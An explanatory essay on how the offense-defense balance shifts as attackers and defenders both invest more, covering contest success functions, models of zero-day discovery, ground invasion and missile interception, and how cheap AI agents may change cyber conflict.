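# How the Offense-Defense Balance Changes as Both Sides Invest More

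## What the offense-defense balance is and what it means for it to scale

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend in a given kind of conflict. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why conquest looked easy in some periods and nearly impossible in others. Researchers now also apply it to cyberattacks, missile strikes and drone swarms.

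The balance scales if it shifts as both sides invest more. Two hostile neighbors might each double their armies, or cheaper technology might let a hacker and the company under attack each do ten times as much work for the same money. Analysts disagree about whether attacking then gets easier or harder. Some expect attackers to gain first and defenders later, and some expect one side to gain throughout. Others think the two efforts roughly cancel, or that the result depends on assets that cheap technology does not supply.

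### Easier for whom, and to do what

Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), calls Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma the classic work on the subject. The security dilemma is that one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, because states then have more to fear from each other and more reason to strike early. James Fearon, for one, has questioned this, suggesting that easy conquest makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, which might deter cautious leaders from starting one.

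Jervis's idea of the relative ease of offense and defense covered both how well money spent on attack performs against money spent on defense and the advantage of moving first. In a 1998 article on how to measure the balance, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued that first-strike advantage is a separate concept and needs its own name. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, accept that suggestion and use "balance" to mean only what each side gets for its investment.

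They also point out that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. The earliest writers meant how easily a state could defeat its opponent's army and take its territory. When the idea is extended to other conflicts, the ease of an attack depends on what the attacker wants. A country with a well-guarded border may have a power grid that is easy to disrupt, and the same hackers may find it easy to steal a company's files but hard to damage its machinery. The ease of an attack also depends on the actors, so a balance can describe one pair, such as England and France, or a typical pair of states in a system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. Most claims about how "the" balance has moved through history are about European states trying to capture territory, and they apply to software or drones only by analogy.

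When Van Evera calls a period "offense dominant", he means that conquest was easier than usual, though he thinks it is almost never easier than defense. A shift toward offense can therefore shrink the defender's advantage without eliminating it.

### A half-finished wall

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a simple example of how the size of investments can matter. A defender prepares for war by building a wall along its border. If the money runs out halfway, the attacker can march through the gap. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome, because it leaves no gap.

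Suppose a complete wall costs 100, moving a force through a gap costs 5, and breaching a complete wall costs 150. If each side spends 50, the wall is half built and the attacker gets in through the gap. If each side spends 100, the wall is complete and the attacker can't afford to breach it. The two sides spend equal amounts and use the same kinds of weapons and fortifications in both cases, so the attack fails in the second case only because total spending is higher.

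Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not extend along the Belgian border, and the German invasion plan relied on that gap. Historians report that cost was a significant reason the French did not extend it. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This counterfactual assumes that France would have spent the extra money on closing the gap, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

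### Putting the balance into a formula

To go beyond walls, one needs a general way to relate what the two sides put in to what the attacker gets out. Economists have such a tool, the contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe it as a function that turns the contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning and losing, and they list tournaments, sports and armed conflict among its uses. Garfinkel and Dafoe adopt a slightly more general version. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's investment and S some measure of the attacker's success. Then F(A, D) is the success that the attacker can expect:

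E[S] = F(A, D)

S can be a plain yes or no, in which case F is a probability. It can also be a quantity, such as the area of land an attacker takes or the number of secret software flaws it finds. Investment can be measured in money, in capabilities (for armies, headcount adjusted for quality), or in the utility each side gives up in order to fight. Money is easy to count but may be a poor guide to fighting power. Strategists often care most about lost utility, but nobody can measure it well.

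F lets us see a problem with a popular way of stating the balance. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the investment ratio the attacker needs for victory, so if it takes $3 million of offense to beat $1 million of defense, the balance is 3 to 1. But if 3 to 1 is *the* balance, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and $3 billion just enough to beat $1 billion. A single fixed ratio therefore assumes that scale does not matter, and the wall example shows how that assumption can fail.

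Glaser and Kaufmann avoided the problem, apparently without drawing attention to it. They compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender *has deployed*, so their ratio applies to one level of defense and can change when that level changes. Under both definitions, victory is still all or nothing, and certain once the attacker has spent enough. This doesn't fit well with cases like a cyberattack on another country's infrastructure, where it is more natural to talk about odds and degrees of damage.

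(The figure 3 to 1 also circulates as a military rule of thumb with a different meaning: an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength *at the point of assault* to break through. An attacker who can choose that point may manage this with a smaller army overall, if the defender has spread its troops thinly.)

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the fixed figure with two measures that both depend on D. These measures generalize two that Van Evera proposed for conquest: the chance that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources, and the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success.

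*Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's at some value r and gives the attacker's expected success:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

*Ratio-for-success* fixes the level of success s that the attacker wants. It divides the defender's investment by the least that the attacker must spend to reach that level:

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

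Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's investment, D, in the numerator, so a larger ratio means an easier attack. Under this convention, Lynn-Jones's 3 to 1 becomes one third. In the hypothetical wall example, success-from-a-ratio at equal spending falls from certain entry to no entry, and ratio-for-success falls from 50/5 = 10 to 100/150, or about 0.67.

The balance undergoes offensive scaling if a measure of it rises as D grows, and defensive scaling if the measure falls. If the measure rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones, the pattern is offensive-then-defensive scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe found this pattern in their models of ground invasion and of the search for software vulnerabilities. The two measures usually move together, so looking at one is often enough.

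### Two formulas that disagree about scale

What does F look like? The most common answer goes back to Gordon Tullock, an economist who published on contests in 1967 and 1980. He was studying rent-seeking, meaning the money and effort that people spend to win privileges such as a monopoly or a protective tariff. In the simplest version of his formula, the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

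F(A, D) = A / (A + D)

Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates the ratio form with two political parties whose chances of reaching office equal their shares of total advertising. Under this form, an attacker with half the defender's budget wins one time in three, whether the budgets are 1 and 2 or 1 billion and 2 billion.

Jack Hirshleifer offered a rival. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that the outcome might depend on the difference between the two investments:

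F(A, D) = 1 / (1 + e^(D−A))

Here the same poorer attacker wins 27% of the time when the budgets are 1 against 2, and almost never when they are 10 against 20. The table applies both formulas to hypothetical budgets, first with a poorer attacker and then with a richer one.

| The two budgets | Poorer attacker, ratio form | Poorer attacker, difference form | Richer attacker, ratio form | Richer attacker, difference form |
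|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 27% | 67% | 73% |
| 2 and 4 | 33% | 12% | 67% | 88% |
| 5 and 10 | 33% | 0.7% | 67% | 99.3% |
| 10 and 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 67% | 99.995% |

Under the ratio form, growing both budgets by the same factor doesn't change the offense-defense balance. Under the difference form, it helps whichever side has the bigger budget. If the budgets are equal, both formulas give each side a 50% chance of success at every size. Someone who uses the difference form to argue that growth favors defense is therefore also assuming that defenders have bigger budgets, which needs its own evidence.

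Ratio-for-success leads to the same conclusion. For a one-in-three chance of success under the ratio form, the attacker must spend half as much as the defender, so the ratio of defender to attacker spending stays at 2 however much the defender spends. Under the difference form, the attacker must spend about 1.3 against a defender who spends 2, and about 19.3 against one who spends 20, so the ratio falls from about 1.5 to just above 1.

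The disagreement can be explained by different assumptions about luck. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun note that the game theory of conflict often assumes multiplicative noise, but that additive noise like Hirshleifer's may be equally plausible depending on the application. Roughly, if chance multiplies each side's strength by a random factor, doubling both budgets also doubles the effect of luck, so the odds don't change. If chance instead adds or subtracts an amount whose typical size doesn't depend on the budgets, doubling both budgets doubles the gap between the sides but not the effect of luck, so the gap eventually outweighs luck as budgets grow.

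Hirshleifer wanted a second formula partly because, under the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything to an opponent who invests any amount. He found this unreasonable, since a state that surrenders may still keep something. Under the difference form with the numbers above, an attacker who spends nothing against a defender who spends 2 still has a 12% chance of winning. Mutual disarmament also can never last under the ratio form. If neither side has spent anything, the first to spend even a tiny amount raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so someone will always do it. Under the difference form, that first investment brings only a small gain, so peace can be stable.

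He suggested that the ratio form suits combat under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. By that test, many real attacks look closer to the difference form. But the ratio form has respectable theoretical support. Jia and colleagues sort the theoretical foundations of contest functions into four types and find that the ratio form can be derived from all four, though this does not settle whether any particular kind of attack follows it.

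Tullock's general version raises each budget to a power m, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter". With m = 2, an attacker with half the defender's budget wins one time in five instead of one in three. This figure is the same at every scale, so m changes how much a larger budget helps but doesn't make the attacker's chances depend on scale. Hirshleifer's own formula multiplies the difference D−A by a parameter k, which determines how large the budgets must be before the attacker's chances collapse. The table sets k to 1. At k = 0.04, which he uses in his examples, an attacker with 10 against 20 wins about 40% of the time, and at the same ratio the collapse comes only when the budgets are in the hundreds. So even if the difference form is right, we can't tell whether 10 against 20 is a lot of investment or a little without data on the conflict in question.

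If the spending ratio stays fixed, neither formula can produce a balance that favors attackers at first and defenders later. To produce that shift, F has to include a property of the target, such as a border's limited length or a program's limited number of flaws.

### Ratio, total and technology

Arguments about the offense-defense balance often conflate three changes: one side spends more relative to the other, both sides spend more, or the tools change so that the same investment has a different effect. The formulas help distinguish these changes. For example, if an attacker invests 10 and a defender invests 20, the ratio form gives the attacker a 33% chance of success.

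- If the attacker raises its budget to 20, the ratio has changed, and its chance goes to 50%. The balance in the sense of F is exactly what it was; the attacker simply bought more.
- If both multiply their budgets by ten, the total has changed. The chance stays at 33% under the ratio form and falls to practically nothing under the difference form.
- If a new technology makes each unit of defense count double, F itself has changed. The defender's 20 now works like 40, and the attacker's chance drops to 20%.

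The three can interact. Van Evera gives the example of a force ratio between two states that shifts from 2 to 1 in one state's favor to 2 to 1 against it. If conquest requires three times the other side's forces, the shift hardly matters, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If one and a half times is enough, the shift changes which state can conquer the other.

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three pathways by which new technology can move the balance:

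1. It can create a new form of conflict with a balance of its own, as computers did with cyberattacks.
2. It can change the character of an existing form of conflict, and so change F. Machine guns and barbed wire did this to ground invasion in time for the First World War, and European governments failed to see it coming.
3. It can change the quantity of investment that goes into F, either because economic growth gives both sides more to spend or because tools become cheaper and more powerful.

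The third pathway has had much less attention than the other two. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this neglect was understandable, since most of the literature was about ground invasions and often measured investment in soldiers. Technology multiplies soldiers much less directly than it multiplies, say, the software vulnerabilities a team can find. They expected the pathway to become hard to ignore as conflict becomes more automated. Copying a program costs very little, and the cost of running it tends to fall with the price of computing.

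Recent AI systems fit this description well. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. When tokens get cheaper, or each token accomplishes more, an attacker can run more agents against a system for the same money, and the defender can run more agents to check it.

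Whether this counts as a change in F or a change in A and D depends on the unit of investment. Measured in dollars, neither investment has grown, but the same dollars produce different results, which looks like the second pathway. Measured in capability, such as the amount of competent searching each side can do, both investments have grown and F can stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe take the capability view when they discuss automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. That view is more useful here because it lets us treat a price cut as a question about scaling. In the hypothetical table, a tenfold fall in the price of capability moves the two sides from 1 against 2 to 10 against 20 with no extra spending. The ratio form then implies that the attacker's chance of success stays the same, while the difference form implies that it falls almost to zero.

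This result assumes that both sides get the same tenfold gain at the same time. If attackers adopt the new tools a year before defenders do, or if the tools are better at breaking into systems than at repairing them, the ratio of effective investment also changes. AI may also change F directly. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same vulnerabilities more often than human searchers would, which would favor the defender at any level of spending.

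## The view that attackers gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that in many conflicts, as both sides invest more, the attacker first gains by getting through gaps in the defense, and the defender later gains by closing them. They develop this idea with models of the search for software vulnerabilities and of ground invasion, and then ask what the two models have in common.

### Two searches through the same software

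The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days in Windows. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Attackers search for vulnerabilities to exploit and defenders search for vulnerabilities to fix, so better search tools help both sides.

Let N be the total number of vulnerabilities in the defender's systems, and let A and D be the effort that the attacker and the defender put into searching over some period. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, until none are left. The attacker is any party that wants zero-days for a particular system. The defender is everyone with an interest in patching it, taken together, so "equal effort" means that one hacking group works as hard as the software's maker, its customers and friendly researchers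 combined. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest of the formula is the share of all vulnerabilities that the defender has missed. Since the two sides search independently, each vulnerability the attacker finds has the same chance of being one the defender missed. With N = 10 and equal effort, the formula gives the following values.

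| Effort by each side | Vulnerabilities the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The turning point comes when each side has found half of the vulnerabilities. At effort 1, one more unit of attacker effort adds 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has missed 90% of the vulnerabilities. One more unit of defender effort removes only 0.1, because the attacker has found just one of the ten and the defender has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. At effort 8, the attacker's next unit adds 0.2 zero-days and the defender's next unit removes 0.8.

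Ratio-for-success, the defender's effort divided by the least effort the attacker needs, follows the same path. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 against a defender effort of 1, 2 against 5, and 5 against 8, so the ratio rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls to 1.6. Against a defender effort of 9, the attacker has to find all ten vulnerabilities. Above 9, no amount of effort is enough to expect one zero-day, and once the defender has found all ten, the attacker gets none.

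This result conflicts with Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that a vulnerability found by a defender is unlikely to be one that an attacker has also found. If so, defensive searching hardly reduces the attacker's supply of zero-days, and more searching by both sides strongly favors attackers. The formula is consistent with this argument as long as D is small compared with N. If a system has 1,000 vulnerabilities and the defender finds 10, the attacker's expected number of zero-days falls by 1%. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's 2017 study of zero-days for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, supports Rescorla's claim about rediscovery, though Garfinkel and Dafoe do not consider it conclusive. The disagreement is about whether defenders will ever search enough to make D a large part of N.

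The attacker's advantage can also last longer than the expected number of zero-days suggests, because many attackers need only one way in. Suppose, to refine the example, that each side finds exactly one of the ten vulnerabilities per unit of effort. At effort 9, each side misses one, and the attacker has a zero-day unless both missed the same one. Its chance of having at least one is therefore 90%, the same as at effort 1. The chance is above 97% at every whole number from 2 to 8, and it falls to zero only at effort 10, when the defender finds the last vulnerability. Against an attacker who needs a single zero-day, the defender therefore gets most of its benefit at the last step, and has gained very little after finding 80% of the vulnerabilities.

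### Troops and space

Analysts of land warfare reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. In a 1960 article, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs some minimum ratio of troops to space to hold a front without gaps. An attacker can concentrate on a weak point and break through easily below that ratio, but the defender does much better above it, so larger armies can favor defense. John Mearsheimer and others later extended the idea, often to estimate how many troops NATO would need to stop a Soviet invasion. The most thorough treatment that Garfinkel and Dafoe know of is a 1991 study by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, which uses a model with several dozen parameters. In that model, adding forces to both sides helps the attacker take territory when force levels are low and hinders the attacker when they are high.

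Garfinkel and Dafoe built a much simpler model to isolate the mechanism. The defender tries to stop the invasion at the border, which has N points where the attacker might strike. Success, S, is the size of the force that gets through the line, on the view that a larger force can take more territory and attack the remaining defenders from behind. Two quantities matter besides the size of the armies:

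- B is the local force ratio that the attacker needs to break through. Defenders fight from cover, so B is usually greater than 1.
- M is the largest force that is useful at one point. Beyond it, soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way, endanger each other and make a better target for artillery.

The defender doesn't know where the attack will come. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, the defender spreads its army evenly and the attacker fills as many points as it can to the cap M. At each point, the attackers lose B soldiers for every defender, and the survivors break through. Adding up the survivors across all points gives the contest success function.

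With ten points, a required ratio of 2 to 1 and a cap of 1, equal armies produce these results.

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through at each point | Total force that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

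At size 5, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker would need more than one unit at a point to break through, which exceeds the cap. In general, the line holds once the defender has N × M / B units, no matter how large the attacker's army is.

If B is 1 instead of 2, defenders have no local advantage, and the figures for whole-number army sizes match those in the zero-day table: 0.9 at size 1, 2.5 at size 5 and 0 at size 10. The curve therefore turns down even without a local advantage. The advantage makes it turn down sooner and reach zero at 5 units instead of 10.

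The cap matters far more. Without it, the attacker could send its whole army to one point, where it would meet a tenth of the defenders and get 80% of its troops through. This would hold at any scale, so the attacker would keep gaining as both armies grew. The conclusion that large armies favor the defender therefore depends on there being a limit to how many troops can usefully crowd together. That assumption is standard in the military literature and seems reasonable for soldiers and tanks.

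Arms reductions can therefore make invasion easier. If each army in the example shrinks from 5 to 3, a force of 1.2 gets through a line that was previously secure.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the 1944 Allied landings in Normandy as their example. The Allies depended on having far more troops than the Germans where they landed. They achieved this partly through a long disinformation campaign that forced the German army to guard many plausible landing sites. In the model's terms, the deception raised N. A defender who has to guard twenty points instead of ten needs 10 units to be secure instead of 5. The Allies also seem to have been close to the cap on useful concentration, since they had trouble with congestion, particularly on Sword Beach, even though they landed on five beaches and in several waves. Even with their local superiority, they took much heavier casualties than the defenders, as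 one would expect if B is high for an assault from the sea.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have comfortably defended every site where they thought a landing was plausible, while with much smaller forces the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve anything. Both claims are plausible but nobody can check them, and the first depends on Germany sending its extra divisions to the French coast and not to another front. The landings are good evidence that surprise and crowding work roughly as in the model, but not that the curve rises and falls, because they happened at only one level of force. The main support for the curve is that the much more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues has the same shape.

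### Four conditions that produce the pattern

In both models, each side spends money to cover points on an attack surface, up to some maximum per point. A local contest success function determines how well the attacker does at each point, and an aggregation rule combines these local results into an overall result. In the invasion model, the points are places on the front, coverage is the number of troops at each place, and the rule adds up the forces that get through. In the software model, the points are vulnerabilities, coverage is whether a side has found the vulnerability, and the rule counts the zero-days.

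Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four properties that are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling in any conflict of this form:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender covers a point fully, the attacker gets approximately nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have significant success at one or more points, because it covers them much better than the defender does.
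- Aggregative success: if the attacker fails at every point, it fails overall, and significant success at one point means significant success overall.

If both budgets grow from zero at a fixed ratio, the attacker starts with no success. At some level of investment, it succeeds at one or more points (gap exploitation), which counts as overall success (aggregative success), so its overall success must rise. At a higher level, the defender covers every point fully (defensive saturation). The attacker then fails at each point (local defense superiority) and therefore fails overall (aggregative success), so its overall success must come back down.

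These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that lacks one might still show the pattern. But the proof requires all of them, and each can realistically fail.

Without local defense superiority, full coverage doesn't protect the defender. In the zero-day example, if one fix in five doesn't work, a defender who finds all ten vulnerabilities still leaves two that the attacker can use, and searching harder won't help because there are no more to find. Local defense superiority is a fairly easy condition to meet in ground combat, where it holds as long as defenders are at least a match for equal numbers of attackers.

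Without defensive saturation, the curve may never turn down, as in the invasion model without the cap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can reach saturation, but they think a large enough defensive drone swarm might.

If the attacker can't exploit gaps in the defense, it has no initial gain to lose later. For example, a defender who always learns where the invasion will come can move its whole army there. If the two armies are equal in size, the attacker then never gets the 2 to 1 ratio it needs, however large the armies are. The curve rises at first because the defender is uncertain where the attack will come, so better surveillance could reduce or remove that rise.

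The assumption of aggregative success can fail in two ways. First, an attacker who fails at every point on the list might still succeed by another route. For example, a company could fix every vulnerability in its software and still lose its files because an employee gives away a password. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that work by deceiving people to future research. Second, success at one point may not be enough. If a target has several layers of protection and the attacker needs a zero-day for each, as an operation like Stuxnet might, then one zero-day is worth little and the attacker's gains start later than the basic model implies.

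The proof shows that the curve rises at first and eventually falls, but the curve could rise and fall several times in between. Even the simple invasion model has a small dip. The force that gets through is 1.2 for armies of size 2, 1.0 for size 2.5 and 1.2 again for size 3, because the extra half unit isn't enough to break through at a third point. A small observed shift toward defense therefore doesn't prove that the peak has passed.

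### Relaxing the assumptions

In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe examine each model's assumptions and report that reasonable changes do not challenge the basic mechanism. In the invasion model, these changes include reinforcements and a more realistic law of attrition. In the vulnerability model, they include correlated discoveries and diminishing returns to effort. But such changes can still move the turning point a long way or alter who benefits in practice. The assumptions about software matter most for current debates about AI.

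#### Correlated discoveries

The attacker's zero-days are the vulnerabilities it finds minus those that both sides find. With independent searches at effort 5, both sides find the same 2.5 vulnerabilities on average, which leaves the attacker with 2.5. If they use similar tools and the overlap is 4, the attacker is left with 1. If their tools are identical and find the same vulnerabilities in the same order, the attacker gets none at any equal level of effort. Correlation between the searches therefore helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it might even offset the attacker's initial gains from better tools, so they call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous and suggest measuring how often different automated tools find the same vulnerabilities. But a sophisticated attacker would try to search in unusual places, because it benefits only from vulnerabilities the defender misses,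 and this would reduce the overlap.

#### Diminishing returns

In the basic model, the tenth vulnerability is no harder to find than the first. Real searches probably find the easy ones first. Suppose instead that an effort of x finds 10 × (1 − e^(−x/10)) of the ten vulnerabilities, so that each unit of effort finds a little less than the one before. The attacker's expected number of zero-days still rises to a peak of 2.5 and then falls. But at effort 10, where the attacker has no zero-days in the basic model, each side has found only 6.3 vulnerabilities and the attacker can expect 2.3 zero-days. At effort 30 it can still expect about 0.5. The defender never quite reaches saturation, and getting close takes several times more effort than the basic model implies.

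#### One round

Both models apply all the investment at once and look only at the final result. In a footnote, Garfinkel and Dafoe say they expect the same pattern with several rounds but have not explored this in depth. For software, the order of discovery could matter a lot. If the attacker finds a vulnerability in March and the defender finds it in June, it is not a zero-day under the formula, although the attacker had three months to use it. The next table is an illustration, not a result from the literature. It assumes that both sides search at the same steady speed, so when both find a vulnerability, the attacker is first half the time.

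| Effort by each side | Zero-days at the end of the period | Vulnerabilities that the attacker knew before the defender did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The final column never declines. If the attacker needs only a brief lead, its gains grow with investment and level off at half of the vulnerabilities. If the attacker needs more time, the defender still benefits when both sides invest more, because faster searching shortens each lead. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with weak cyber defenses, cites Ablon and Bogart's finding that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. With a delay like that, many short leads are worthless to the attacker. The faster attackers can write exploits, the closer the real situation comes to the final column.

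The basic model also takes the attacker's effort as given. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender instead commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides whether to search at all. (In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds.) An attacker who expects the defender to find the vulnerability first, or to repair the damage quickly, may decide not to search. This would favor the defender, because an attacker could give up well before the defender has found every vulnerability.

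#### New vulnerabilities

In the basic model N is fixed, but developers keep adding code, which introduces new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this when they discuss the long run. Their conclusion that defense wins requires defenders to find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems, and to find them faster than new ones appear.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as arriving continually and waiting until someone deals with them. In one example, vulnerabilities arrive four times as fast, and attackers and defenders also work four times as fast. The number of open vulnerabilities at a typical moment stays the same, although four times as many come and go each month, presumably along with four times as many exploits. Defenders never get ahead of the supply, so the balance doesn't shift toward defense at high levels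 of investment. This result depends on AI speeding up the arrival of vulnerabilities as much as it speeds up everything else. If AI instead finds vulnerabilities much faster than new code adds them, the supply shrinks and something like the original curve returns.

#### Patches that arrive at once

The formula treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed vulnerabilities in PaperCut, a print-management product. The agents first got code running on a real victim's system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. These vulnerabilities were already public, not zero-days, so the basic model would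 count them as a success for the defender.

Cosandal and colleagues model discovery and patching separately. The defender must first find each vulnerability, which then joins a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers who are exploiting it attract others. The average number of exploits per vulnerability is finite only if the defender's discovery rate and spare patching capacity (its maximum patching rate minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities arrive) are both greater than the growth rate of the attacker population. Otherwise the average is infinite, because although most vulnerabilities are still exploited a limited number of times, a few stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they dominate the average.

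In this model, an equal improvement on both sides can make the defender much worse off. In a hypothetical example with all rates per week, each active attacker attracts 3 others and drops out at a rate of 2, so the attacker population grows at a rate of 1. The defender finds vulnerabilities at a rate of 1.5, patches them at a rate of 3 and receives 1 new vulnerability, which leaves spare patching capacity of 2. The discovery rate and the spare capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate, so the average number of exploits per vulnerability is finite. If one outside attacker also arrives each week, the formula gives an average of just under 8. If AI then doubles the rate at which attackers attract others and the defender's discovery and patching rates, the attacker population grows at 6 − 2 = 4. Spare patching capacity rises to 5, which still exceeds the attackers' growth rate, but discovery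 rises only to 3, so the average becomes infinite.

The attackers' growth rate is the difference between two rates, and doubling only the larger one quadrupled the difference. If AI also doubled the smaller one, the rate at which attackers finish and leave, the growth rate would only double, to 2, and the defender would stay ahead. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which attackers lose interest in a vulnerability over time. In that version, the number of exploits per vulnerability has a ceiling, so the average can't become infinite. I would therefore treat the infinite average as a warning about bottlenecks, not a forecast.

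The more robust lesson is how to divide the defender's investment. Cosandal and colleagues show that a defender with a fixed total of discovery and patching speed does best to set aside enough patching capacity to match the arrival of new vulnerabilities, then split the rest evenly between discovery and patching. If the total is 10 and 2 new vulnerabilities arrive each week, the defender should discover at a rate of 4 and patch at a rate of 6. AI tools that only find vulnerabilities move the defender away from that split unless patching also speeds up.

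### Where a real conflict stands on the curve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article for a military-policy audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that growth in existing capabilities is easier to forecast than the effect of a new kind of weapon, because both sides have to learn the tactics for a new weapon by trial and error. But one has to know the current level of effort to forecast even the direction of a shift. Doubling effort raises the attacker's expected zero-days from 0.9 to 1.6 if effort starts at 1, but lowers them from 2.5 to zero if it starts at 5.

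The models do not supply that starting point. For software, it depends on the share of vulnerabilities the defender has already found, and nobody knows the total. A defender who has found 500 vulnerabilities in a large program is almost done if the program had 520 but has barely started if it had 50,000. For invasions, it depends on how many places the attacker could plausibly strike, which the attacker can increase by deception.

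The formula suggests one way to estimate where a piece of software sits on the curve. If the two sides search independently, the defender should have found the same share of the attacker's vulnerabilities as of all vulnerabilities. Low rediscovery, as in the RAND study, would then place the software of that period on the left side of the curve, where more investment favors attackers. High rediscovery would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that defenders have found most of the vulnerabilities, or only that both sides now use the same tools and miss the same ones.

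The models also don't give dates. "First" and "later" refer to levels of investment, and they describe a sequence in time only if both sides keep investing more and the attack surface doesn't grow as fast. Different targets can also be at different points at the same time. A small program that many people have tested for years may be near the right-hand end, while a hospital's old, custom-built system may be near the left. The same cheap AI tool could then make the program safer and the hospital's system easier to attack.

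## The view that attackers gain because every target must be defended

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and of the search for vulnerabilities, attackers eventually do worse as both sides invest more because the defender can cover everything worth attacking. Defenders in other conflicts may never achieve this. Defensive weapons sometimes miss, so a larger attack may get more through even if the defense grows in proportion. A defender with many targets must also divide its budget among them, while the attacker can choose one. Both problems exist at any scale, but certain conditions must hold for them to make attack easier as investment grows.

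### Interceptors that miss

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that shoots down incoming missiles with missiles of its own. They borrow a simple model from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles in one salvo, and the defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its intended missile with probability P and never hits another one. A missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is then:

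E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

D/A is the number of interceptors per missile, so (1 − P)^(D/A) is the chance that all of a missile's interceptors miss. Multiplying this by A gives the expected number of missiles that survive, and multiplying that by Q gives the expected number that hit. The table uses the hypothetical values Q = 1, meaning every surviving missile hits, and P = 0.7.

| Missiles | Interceptors per missile | Total interceptors | Expected hits |
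|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 391 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5,825 | 0.9 |

Two interceptors both miss 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so 10 missiles produce 0.9 hits and 100 produce 9. To keep hits at 0.9 against 100 missiles, the defender needs about 3.9 interceptors for each. The attack has grown tenfold, and the defense has had to grow almost twentyfold. (Interceptors come in whole numbers, so in practice the defender would fire four at each missile and expect 0.8 hits.)

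Both measures of the balance show offensive scaling. Success-from-a-ratio grows in proportion to the investments. Ratio-for-success grows more slowly, by about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in missiles, but it never stops growing.

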